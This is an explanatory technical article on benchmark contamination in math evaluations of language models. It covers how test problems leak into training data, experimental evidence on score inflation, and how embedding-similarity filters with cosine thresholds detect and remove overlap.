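# Removing math benchmark contamination with embedding-similarity thresholds

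## What is benchmark contamination?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains problems that researchers later use to test it, or close equivalents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "any leakage of the evaluation data within the training data" and distinguishes cases where only the question leaked from cases where the answer leaked too. Decontamination is the process of finding and removing this overlap.

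A language model gets its abilities from training data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns from smaller collections of worked problems, instructions and feedback. To measure the result, researchers test the model on a benchmark, or test set, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and report the share it gets right. The problems are a sample, and the score is an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same kind that it has not seen.

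The estimate fails if the model has met the test problems already. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems, and 100 of the 500 problems in a test were in its training data with their answers, which it now reproduces. It scores 68%, and the eight extra points look exactly like skill. (Real gains depend on the kind of overlap.)

### The math test sets

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that people wrote for the dataset, including 1,319 in the test set. MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues released the same year, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Its subjects range from prealgebra to precalculus. Running all 5,000 test problems is slow, so most researchers now use a subset of 500 called MATH-500. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026)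 describes it as a uniform random sample that represents the full test set's mix of subjects and difficulty.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam that the Mathematical Association of America sets each year for the top scorers in its earlier contests. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training groups of models that uses the exam as a test, gives the rules: 15 problems, three hours, no calculators, and integer answers from 0 to 999, which a program can grade by exact match. The exam has two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, and a benchmark such as "AIME 2025" usually combines them into 30 problems.

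Leading models have little room left to improve on these tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score observed. On MATH-500, the five best models in their data, all from 2025, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread of five problems. They also recorded contamination as a known fault of that benchmark. On GSM8K, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already reported 95.2% for a model of only 7 billion parameters in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. *Riemann-Bench* (April 2026) reported near-perfect AIME scores for frontier models. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena, a public platform that runs models on math tests, has retired its competition benchmarks as models improved. It now takes its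 questions from recent research papers, and the best model already scores 80.6% on the current set.

The older tests are still in regular use for smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses AIME 2024 and 2025 to compare smaller open models. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (October 2026), which covers distillation (training one model on the output of another), includes GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME among its benchmarks. Developers also use these tests to choose training data. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers compared three candidate mixtures of training text by predicting scores on 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. For a model with 31 billion parameters, the predicted averages were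 57.4, 56.7 and 55.1, and they chose the first mixture. Because these averages are so close, a leak that added two or three points for one mixture but not another could change the decision. The same leak would hardly show among the top models, which all score 98% or more.

### How math problems get into training data

*K2-Horizon* lists three sources of contamination: web pages that quote benchmark problems, public datasets that include a benchmark's test set, and synthetic data built from benchmark problems.

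Web crawls and public datasets mostly introduce copies of test problems. Competition problems circulate on forums and study sites, usually with solutions attached, and crawlers collect them along with other web text. Public datasets can spread copies in bulk, since someone who merges several collections can easily include a test set. *K2-Horizon* describes a search of its training data for runs of text shared with the benchmarks. Excluding two collections still in progress, the developers removed 966 documents that matched GSM8K test problems and 1,462 that matched MATH-500. The GSM8K documents matched more than five test problems each on average, compared with barely more than one for MATH-500. That pattern would fit files that reproduce long stretches of GSM8K and pages that discuss a single MATH problem, though the counts alone can't confirm this. AIME 2025 had no matches. Across all benchmarks,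 contaminated documents made up at most 0.026% of any one dataset, but even that small share can matter because MATH-500 has only 500 problems.

Contamination is harder to trace in synthetic data. Developers who don't have enough good problems have a language model write new ones from old ones. For one of their training sets, Yang and colleagues combined 190,000 existing problems with 205,000 new ones that they generated by varying problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They also had a model translate 75,000 of the existing problems into Chinese. Starting from training problems was the right choice, but MATH's training set contains near-twins of MATH test problems, so a variation on a training problem can be very similar to a test problem even if nobody used the test set. Rewriting makes tracing harder still, because it changes the wording of any leaked problem. About 10 trillion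 tokens (word fragments) of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining text are synthetic, and part of that consists of solved math problems that a model rewrote as study guides and dialogues.

### Types of overlap

One problem from the MATH test set asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯ + 10 is divided by 9. The answer is 1. A training item can resemble it in several ways:

| Type of overlap | Example of a training item | Its answer |
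|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same sentence, on a web page | 1 |
| Paraphrase | Add up the first ten positive whole numbers and share the total among nine people. How many are left over? | 1 |
| Translation | Quel est le reste de la division de 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯ + 10 par 9 ? | 1 |
| Number-changed variant | The same question, with 8 in place of 9 | 7 |
| Same method | Find the remainder when 3 + 6 + 9 + ⋯ + 60 is divided by 11. | 3 |
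| Same topic | Find the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. | 2 |

The number-changed variant is a real example that Yang and colleagues found in MATH's training set. They also found a question about terminating decimals that has 1400 where the test problem has 1375, and one about a girl's savings passing $2 instead of $5. The other rows are illustrations.

In the first three rows, a model that has only memorized the answer still answers the test problem correctly. In the fourth, the memorized answer is wrong, but a model that has learned the solution only has to redo the last step. The same-method problem also requires summing a regular series and then dividing, but with different material. The last problem is also about remainders, but its natural solution uses the repeating pattern of powers of 2, so practice on it would help with the test problem only as much as any practice with remainders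 would.

Where contamination stops along this range is partly a matter of judgment. Everyone counts an exact copy, and most accounts also count a semantic duplicate, meaning a training item that poses essentially the same problem in different words, such as a paraphrase or translation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which a training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. That includes more general problems with the same solution, and seems to include many number-changed variants. Yang and colleagues took a similar view in practice, removing their three variants from the training data even though they conceded that these were not exact duplicates. Problems that share only a method or topic with a test item are legitimate training data,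 and a developer who removed all of them would be testing the model on subjects it had not been trained on.

### Word matching and embeddings

The traditional way to look for overlap is to compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and two texts have n-gram overlap if they share one. The developer picks a length, lists every run of that length in the test problems, and searches the training data for each one. Ravaut and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-2 used runs of 8 words, those of GPT-3 used 13 words, and those of Llama 3 used 8 tokens. Shorter runs flag more real copies but also more stock phrases that unrelated problems share. Yang and colleagues used runs of 13 and, to account for common mathematical expressions, also required the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, to exceed a ratio of 0.6.

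Word matching works well on copied problems but badly on reworded ones. In the table above, the paraphrase and the test problem ("What is the remainder when…") do not share even two consecutive words, so no usable run length would connect them. The translation shares little besides the numbers. The number-changed variant matches the test problem word for word up to the final digit, so word matching flags it even though its answer is different, and misses the two items that ask the same question. The *K2-Horizon* developers, who match runs of 8 tokens, state that their search won't find a paraphrased or translated problem, so the absence of AIME 2025 matches rules out little beyond copies. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the gap on two programming benchmarks, not math. They applied GPT-3's 13-gram rule to pairs of training and test items that a language model had confirmed as duplicates.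 The rule removed 6.09% of the pairs for one benchmark and 0.10% for the other.

Embeddings are an attempt to compare meaning instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, assigns to a text. The numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. For example, the encoder in the *K2-Horizon* developers' document search produces 768 numbers per passage. Training adjusts the encoder to place texts with similar meanings close together, whatever words they use. "Remainder" and "left over" should then be near each other, and so should the French "reste" if the encoder has learned several languages.

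To detect contamination, an embedding-similarity filter computes an embedding for every training problem and every test problem, then finds the nearest training problem for each test problem. It usually measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.8, and the filter treats any pair at or above it as overlapping. Ravaut and colleagues say this approach is more robust to changes of vocabulary than string matching, but is limited by the need to choose a threshold. Two problems can also have similar embeddings because they share a subject and style, even if they aren't duplicates. For that reason, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings only to find candidate pairs, then had a language model (an "LLM judge") decide whether the two items in each pair were duplicates.

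### Training-side and test-side filtering

When a filter flags a training item and a test problem as a match, training-side filtering removes the training item before training, while test-side filtering removes the test problem before scoring. Either approach can be used with any matching method, and "decontamination" can refer to either one in published accounts.

Developers usually choose training-side filtering because they control the training data. *K2-Horizon* and the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* both describe it. This method leaves the test set whole, so every model is scored on the same problems. But the filtering has to happen before training, because a leak found afterwards is already in the model. For *K2-Horizon*, this meant scanning every data source against 208 benchmarks.

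Test-side filtering is still possible at that point if the evaluator knows what the model trained on. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) filters a set of 135 AIME problems, made up of all 30 from each year from 2022 to 2025 and 15 from the first 2026 exam. Of these, 53 overlapped with DAPO, a public collection of math problems for reinforcement learning, and two more overlapped with the validation data, which left 80. All 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 remained, as did 14 of the 15 from 2026, but only four remained from 2023 and two from 2022. The paper reports accuracy for each year but warns that the 2022 and 2023 figures do not describe those years' complete exams.

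## Which kinds of overlap raise a math score?

A filter only needs to catch the kinds of overlap that make a score misleading. To identify them, researchers add test problems, or altered versions of them, to a model's training data and measure how much the score rises. Copies and reworded copies can both raise it, by amounts that depend on how often the model sees them and what it trains on afterwards. Problems that only resemble the test problems brought no clear gain in the one set of experiments that tried them, which did not use math tests.

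### Reworded test problems

Most developers in 2023 looked for leaks by matching strings of words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that check misses a leak. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrite the problems in the GSM8K test set, and asked again whenever a detection method such as n-gram matching still caught the new version. The rewrites kept the same numbers, story and answer. For example, one problem's opening changed from "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then fine-tuned (trained further) two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, on the rewritten problems and tested them on the originals.

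| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned on reworded test problems | Fine-tuned on the test set itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |

This is close to a worst case, because the models trained on a rewritten version of the whole test. In a parallel experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they went through the rewritten set 16 times. No comparison model was trained on the same number of unrelated word problems, so some of the rise may come from ordinary learning, though that is unlikely to explain the whole jump from 14.6% to 86.7%. The original models were also tested with five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned models with none, but this probably didn't create the gain, since worked examples usually help.

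The MMLU experiment included translations, but the GSM8K one did not. After training on Chinese versions of the questions and answer options, Llama 2 7B scored 74.3% on the English MMLU test, up from 45.3%. Training on translated math problems would probably have a similar effect on a model that reads both languages.

### Copies in pretraining

A real leak is usually much more dilute, with a few copies of a test in a huge body of text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such leaks for MATH in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set added. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens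 long, so one copy makes up about 0.02% of the largest model's training text, and 100 copies about 2%.

A single copy affected the loss but not the score. The score, meaning the share of problems that a model solves, stayed near that of the clean models up to 10 copies, then jumped to its ceiling at around 100. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions, fell with the very first copy. To judge the size of that drop, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss L of models trained with R copies and an amount of computation C:

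L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The second term shrinks as computation grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The estimate was 3.594 for clean training data and 0.0347 for data with 316 copies. Almost every model that had seen at least one copy already had a loss below 3.594. Taken literally, this means one copy lowers the loss more than any amount of extra training on clean text. But the estimated limit is an extrapolation from five small models, and the lower loss did not yet bring more correct answers.

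Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though those copies made up a smaller share of their training text. This makes it hard to say what one copy would do to a model a thousand times larger.

The models had memorized particular texts. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000. This held for every model size and for up to 316 copies. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, Llama 2 could answer problems after training on them in a different wording, probably because it was more capable to begin with. The clean models in the MATH study could solve almost no problems, while the smaller Llama 2 model has 20 times as many parameters as the largest of them and could already solve some word problems.

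The effect of memorized solutions also depends on how the model generates its answers, so a leak that inflates a score under one evaluation setting may barely affect it under another. The jump at 100 copies appeared when the model always chose its most probable next token. With sampling at a temperature of 1, which allows less probable tokens, the scores of models that had seen 1,000 copies fell as much as 40-fold.

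### Training after the leak

Training on more new text can weaken the effect of leaked problems. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, all of it new. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, apparently because the copies of leaked problems became a smaller share of the training text. The number of copies at which extra text began to raise the loss fell from 32 for the smallest model to one for the model with 93 million parameters. This fits a finding by Bordt and colleagues (2025), which *The Contamination Paradox* sets out to explain, that test-set leaks have little or no effect on models trained for as long as leading models usually are.

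Fine-tuning on the MATH training set lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models that had seen more. On versions of the problems with changed numbers, which were new to the models, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The models learned some math but forgot solutions they had memorized, and in heavily contaminated models the forgetting had the larger effect on test loss.

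In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found that the advantage from leaked test problems can fade during pretraining and return after post-training. They took existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and continued their pretraining on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test set. The other version's data included none. In the model they tracked through training, the contaminated version's lead on GSM8K spiked when it was trained on the copies and then faded. By the end of pretraining, five copies gave no consistent advantage. After both versions went through post-training without any leaked problems, the lead returned, exceeding two percentage points in all but one case and reaching four for the smallest model.

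Some of this lead may have been real skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested this with GSMPlus, a set of problems made by altering GSM8K's. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models' lead had grown only on GSM8K. After reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, they also led on GSMPlus, though by less. They had apparently learned something from the leaked problems that carried over to the altered ones. However, these differences are only a few points, and the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

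The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a model's loss before and after fine-tuning, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the accuracy of contaminated and clean models after the same post-training. A model can lose the exact text of a solution and still keep an advantage over a model that was never trained on it. So a developer who finds no score inflation in a pretrained model can't assume that the contamination is harmless, and still has good reason to filter the training data.

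### Semantic duplicates and close neighbours

All these experiments used the test problems themselves or reworded versions. An embedding filter also flags close neighbours that are not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such neighbours raise scores, but on three benchmarks outside math: MuSR, where the model reads a murder mystery and picks the killer from two suspects; ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles; and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

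The researchers split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, on duplicates of one half. Then they tested it on the original problems from both halves. A gain only on the half with duplicates in the training set would suggest that the model had memorized individual problems, while a gain on both halves would mean that it had learned something common to the whole test. For MuSR, the semantic duplicates were new stories with the same underlying logic; for ZebraLogic, they were puzzles with reworded or reordered clues or new categories; and for MBPP, they were reworded tasks with different code. In a separate condition, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the items in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to the test problems by cosine similarity but were not duplicates.

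The table gives accuracy in percent, with the seen half before the slash and the unseen half after it. A single number means the model had not trained on duplicates of either half. Ranges cover several versions of the same condition.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
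| Close neighbours that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised scores by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with the problems they copied. Semantic duplicates helped less with those problems but raised the score on the unseen half by about 7 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Close neighbours made little difference on MuSR and MBPP but lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points.

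These gains warrant caution, partly because Olmo 3 was already contaminated. Its reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, and its training data contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem, so many "unseen" problems were not new to it. The duplicates also came with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and some of the gain depends on which model wrote the reasoning. In a shorter MuSR run, exact duplicates brought accuracy to 87.1% with reasoning from Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

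It is also unclear whether the gains were specific to each test. Spiesberger and colleagues paired each test with a related one, reasoning that a general improvement would raise both scores. Scores on the tests paired with MuSR and ZebraLogic stayed flat, but neither comparison is strong. They paired MuSR with detective puzzles, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing gives about 24%, and ZebraLogic with science questions. For MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the related programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like an improvement in programming than a leak.

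The result for close neighbours is weaker than the table suggests, because some of them were not very close. The nearest neighbours of the MuSR mysteries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR problem. The nearest neighbours of the ZebraLogic puzzles were mostly much easier puzzles. The best comparison is MBPP, where the score rose from 46.4% to 48.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of several points.

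Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller number of semantic duplicates, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 problems was higher than with ordinary examples alone, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of the Olmo 3 gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate of four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 examples comes from an estimate for MBPP problems in Olmo 3's data. That data has no natural duplicates of MuSR problems, so the experiment shows what such a rate could do but is not evidence that published MuSR scores are too high.

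### Are number-changed variants contamination?

Yang, Chiang and colleagues found two GSM8K problems whose equations have the same form but whose names, numbers and sentence order differ. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The question asks for the sum of the father's and brother's current ages, which is 50. In the other problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The sum of Alex's and Allison's current ages is 47. The researchers left open whether training on Diane's problem contaminates Emil's.

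This kind of overlap may raise a score because the hard part of such a problem is turning the story into equations, and a model trained on Diane's version only has to put in new numbers. Yang, Chiang and colleagues worried that models trained this way memorize solutions and do badly on patterns they have not seen, so their scores no longer reflect how well they solve math problems.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, use "variant contamination" to cover problems given new numbers, names, settings or sentence structure. They fine-tuned models on variants of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and reported inflated accuracy even though the training data held no exact copies. Because they combined all four kinds of change, the result doesn't show how much the new numbers contributed.

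Some developers already filter out training problems that use a test problem's method with different numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers a pair of NVIDIA models, describes using an LLM judge to filter the post-training data. The judge has a label for this kind of overlap, and the filter removes an item if the judge rates the overlap's severity at 3 or higher. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models that solve math problems in Bangla, describes a similar check on the test side. The researchers replaced all numbers and variables with placeholders, then compared 435 candidate test problems with 1,030 training problems. The only match was a false positive, which paired a question about least common multiples with one about greatest common divisors.

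However, a model that had only memorized the answer 47 would get Emil's problem wrong. To reach 50, it has to apply the method to new numbers, and training sets are meant to teach methods through examples.

Some test designers rely on the same reasoning. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turns existing problems into templates and fills in different numbers to distinguish understanding from memorization. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) builds on work by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who changed the numbers in MATH problems and found a significant gap between models' scores on the standard test and on the new versions. In the MATH pretraining study, too, memorized solutions did not help once the numbers changed. It seems inconsistent to treat a problem with changed numbers as new enough to expose memorization in a test, but as a copy in training data.

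The evidence shows that memorizing one problem doesn't guarantee success on its variants, but it doesn't rule out that practising on the variants helps with the original. A model trained on hundreds of versions of Emil's problem would surely have an advantage on that problem. None of these studies trained a model only on number-changed variants of math test problems and then tested it on the originals, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

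Much of the disagreement is about what the score should estimate. If it should estimate performance on more grade-school problems like those in GSM8K, Emil's problem is a fair test item and Diane's is fair practice, because new problems of that kind would also reuse familiar templates. If it should estimate performance on problems whose structure is new to the model, any test problem with a twin in the training data inflates the score. The origin of the variants matters under either reading. A developer who generates a thousand training variations of every test problem has fitted the model to that test, even if no problem appears twice. An embedding threshold can't detect where variants came from, because it compares only the texts, and it isn't very sensitive to changed numbers.

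### What to remove, and from which side

In the MuSR results, training on duplicates of one half of the test raised accuracy on the other half just as much. A test-side filter would drop the duplicated half, but the model would still score about 20 points above the original model on the remaining problems. Removing the duplicates from the training data would have prevented the rise. It is uncertain whether math tests behave this way. In the MATH pretraining study, which used small models, memorized solutions did not carry over even to reworded versions of the same problems.

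Removing close neighbours that are not duplicates from the training set deprives the developer of practice material in the subjects the test covers. Removing them from the test set discards problems that were measuring the model properly, and the score becomes noisier because it rests on fewer problems. If training on these neighbours brings no gain, they did not inflate the score, and removing them does not make it more accurate. The MBPP experiment supports the idea that there is no gain in programming, though with a wide margin of error, and the same comparison on a math test is still missing.

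## How does an embedding-similarity filter work?

An embedding-similarity filter starts by preparing the texts, encoding them as vectors and comparing those vectors, whether it removes training items or test problems.

### Preparing the text

The developer first chooses which part of each item to compare. Comparing only the questions finds a leaked problem whatever solution comes with it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* scored only the user's request in each training example. *ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) embedded each question together with its worked solution. Its system retrieves solved problems and shows them to a model while the model works on a test problem. The paper filtered this collection of solved problems and left the test sets unchanged.

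Benchmark items and training data need the same format, because an encoder embeds a question differently when two pages of working follow it. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for MBPP, a set of Python tasks, they joined each task to its solution for instruction data, which pairs prompts with responses, and separated the two for pretraining text.

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that have no mathematical meaning. Math datasets often use LaTeX, a typesetting language with several ways to write the same formula. *LARK* (2026) describes a check on training problems that lowercases the text, collapses repeated spaces and strips redundant LaTeX spacing commands. That check compares runs of characters, but the same clean-up is useful before encoding. Lowercasing carries a small risk of merging distinct symbols in geometry, where *A* is often an angle and *a* is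 the side opposite it.

Developers also strip boilerplate, which is text that many items share, because it makes unrelated problems look alike. An example is an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) removes the instruction at the end of each prompt before comparing two collections of math training problems. Answer options cause a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. Yang, Chiang and colleagues show two different group-theory questions that word matching paired because both offered options such as "True, True" and "False, False".

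Shared background is harder to strip. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, reports that questions from the same paper often repeat long passages and can look similar even when they ask different things. This came up during deduplication of the collection, but a training item and a test problem with the same long set-up would cause the same difficulty.

### Splitting long texts

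A web page may contain one test problem among thirty others. A single vector for the whole page mostly reflects the other thirty, so it may not be close to the test problem's vector. Encoders also have a length limit. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2, for instance, ignores everything after about 384 word fragments by default. Developers therefore cut long texts into chunks and encode each one separately.

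The chunks usually overlap, so that a cut doesn't split a problem in two. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* used chunks of 512 bytes (roughly 85 English words) and started a new one every 256 bytes. A text of 1,024 bytes gives three chunks, covering bytes 1–512, 257–768 and 513–1,024. Any passage of up to 256 bytes fits inside at least one of them. The benchmark questions were cut the same way, and the filter took the highest similarity between any chunk of the training item and any chunk of the question.

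Chunking multiplies the number of vectors, and a long question may score high because one chunk, such as a common definition, matches while the rest differs. Spiesberger and colleagues kept only chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens, which suited the long items they were looking for, but a 50-token minimum would skip many short standalone math questions, including the one about dividing 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯ + 10 by 9.

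### Encoding and comparing

Training items and test problems must go through the same encoder, since the coordinates of one encoder have no meaning in another. If e(t) is the vector of a test problem t and e(x) that of a training item x, their cosine similarity is

cos(e(t), e(x)) = e(t) · e(x) / (‖e(t)‖ ‖e(x)‖)

The dot in the numerator denotes the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors' matching coordinates and adds the results. The double bars denote a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the vectors.

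Most programs do this division once, in advance, by scaling every vector to length 1. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). The inner product of two scaled vectors is their cosine similarity.

The maximum similarity of a test problem is its similarity to the nearest training item:

s(t) = max over all training items x of cos(e(t), e(x))

The filter flags t if s(t) is at or above the threshold. Suppose that a test problem has the vector a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the training set has two items, b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c = (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. Then

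cos(a, b) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

cos(a, c) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

The angle between a and b is about 16 degrees, and the angle between a and c is about 61 degrees. With a threshold of 0.9, only b counts as overlapping with a. A training-side filter deletes b and keeps c. A test-side filter deletes the test problem a, because s(a) = 0.96. If c were the only training item, s(a) would be 0.48 and the filter would keep a.

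Boilerplate shared by two problems can raise their similarity. Suppose a shared instruction added (0, 1, 0) to each of these vectors. The test problem would become (0.6, 1.8, 0) and c would become (0, 1.6, 0.8), and their similarity would rise from 0.48 to 0.85. Real encoders don't combine texts by simple addition, but shared text tends to raise similarities with them too.

### Removing and logging

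In pseudocode, the two kinds of filter look like this:

```
prepare and encode every test problem t and training item x
scale every vector to length 1

TRAINING-SIDE FILTER
for each training item x:
    find the test problem t with the largest e(t) · e(x)
    if e(t) · e(x) >= threshold:
        delete x and log (x, t, similarity)
train the model on what is left
score it on the whole test set

TEST-SIDE FILTER
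for each test problem t:
    find the training item x with the largest e(t) · e(x)
    if e(t) · e(x) >= threshold:
        delete t and log (t, x, similarity)
score the trained model on the test problems that are left
```

A training-side filter checks each training item because the training set can contain many copies of one test problem. If there are 100 copies, the filter has to delete all 100, while a test-side filter deletes only the test problem.

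If a developer splits the training data into chunks, deleting only the flagged chunk may leave the solution behind in the next one. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which covers a model for writing formal proofs, describes a stricter rule. When a match was confirmed, the developers removed the entire training example, with all its chunks and any copies made from it. They used exact matching and set approximate matches aside for manual review, but the rule works equally well after a cosine search. They found matches for 29 of 2,137 test problems and lost little data, since the matching examples made up at most 0.034% of the 33.7 billion training tokens.

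A log of the deleted pairs lets other people see what the filter treated as overlap. Repeating the search after deletion is also useful. Singh and colleagues started with about 600,000 synthetic math problems, removed exact matches and everything with a similarity above 0.90 to a test problem, and had 309,609 left. A second search found no neighbours above the threshold. The highest remaining similarities were 0.898 to a MATH-500 problem and 0.891 to a GSM8K problem. A second search confirms that the program worked as intended, but it can't show that the remaining neighbours are harmless, because it relies on the same encoder and threshold.

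### What the search costs

A full search over M test problems and N training items requires M + N encodings and M × N comparisons. Yang, Chiang and colleagues give its computational complexity as O(MN + M + N), which describes how the work grows with the size of the data.

When the test set is small, encoding the problems takes much longer than comparing their vectors. Comparing 500 test problems with a million training problems requires 500 million inner products. With 768 coordinates per vector, that is 384 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. An encoder with 110 million parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 22 billion operations for a problem of 100 tokens. Comparing the resulting vector with all 500 test problems takes fewer than a million operations.

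Larger encoders and larger datasets require even more compute. Spiesberger and colleagues used an encoder with 8 billion parameters and needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors (H100s) to embed 260 gigabytes of text. That text included all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data.

The developer doesn't have to store every training vector, so memory need not be a problem. A program can keep the test vectors in memory, which takes about 1.5 megabytes for 500 problems, then encode a batch of training items, compare them with the test vectors, record any matches and discard the batch. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* built the set of benchmark vectors once, shared it among all runs and processed the training data in separate pieces.

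When the training set and the benchmark are both large, a vector index reduces the number of comparisons. One common type groups the training vectors into clusters in advance. With a million vectors in 1,000 clusters of about 1,000 each, the program compares a test problem with the 1,000 cluster centres and then searches only the ten nearest clusters, which takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. However, the nearest neighbour may be in a cluster that the program skipped, and the filter then misses an overlap that its threshold would have caught.

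FAISS, a popular open-source library for vector search, offers both approximate indexes and plain ones that compare a query with every stored vector. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* put one collection's vectors, scaled to length 1, in a FAISS inner-product index and looked up the nearest neighbour of each problem in the other collection. In decontamination, the main worry is missing a copy, and the test set is small enough that a full comparison is usually practical.

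### Removing a fixed number of neighbours

Some developers retrieve a fixed number of neighbours for each test problem instead of setting a threshold. *WizardMath* (2023) describes a family of math models trained on problems that GPT-4 wrote by making GSM8K and MATH training problems easier or harder over several rounds. To check for leaks, the developers used the gte-large encoder to retrieve the five training problems most similar to each GSM8K and MATH test problem. GPT-4 then rated how similar each one was to the test problem, and the developers removed the top two.

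The developers report that filtering cut the training set by 30,000 problems, from 448,000 to 418,000. The two test sets have 6,319 problems in total, so removing two neighbours for each would delete at most 12,638. Removing all five neighbours would delete up to 31,595, which is much closer to the reported drop. Either the developers removed more than two neighbours per test problem, or another filter removed the rest.

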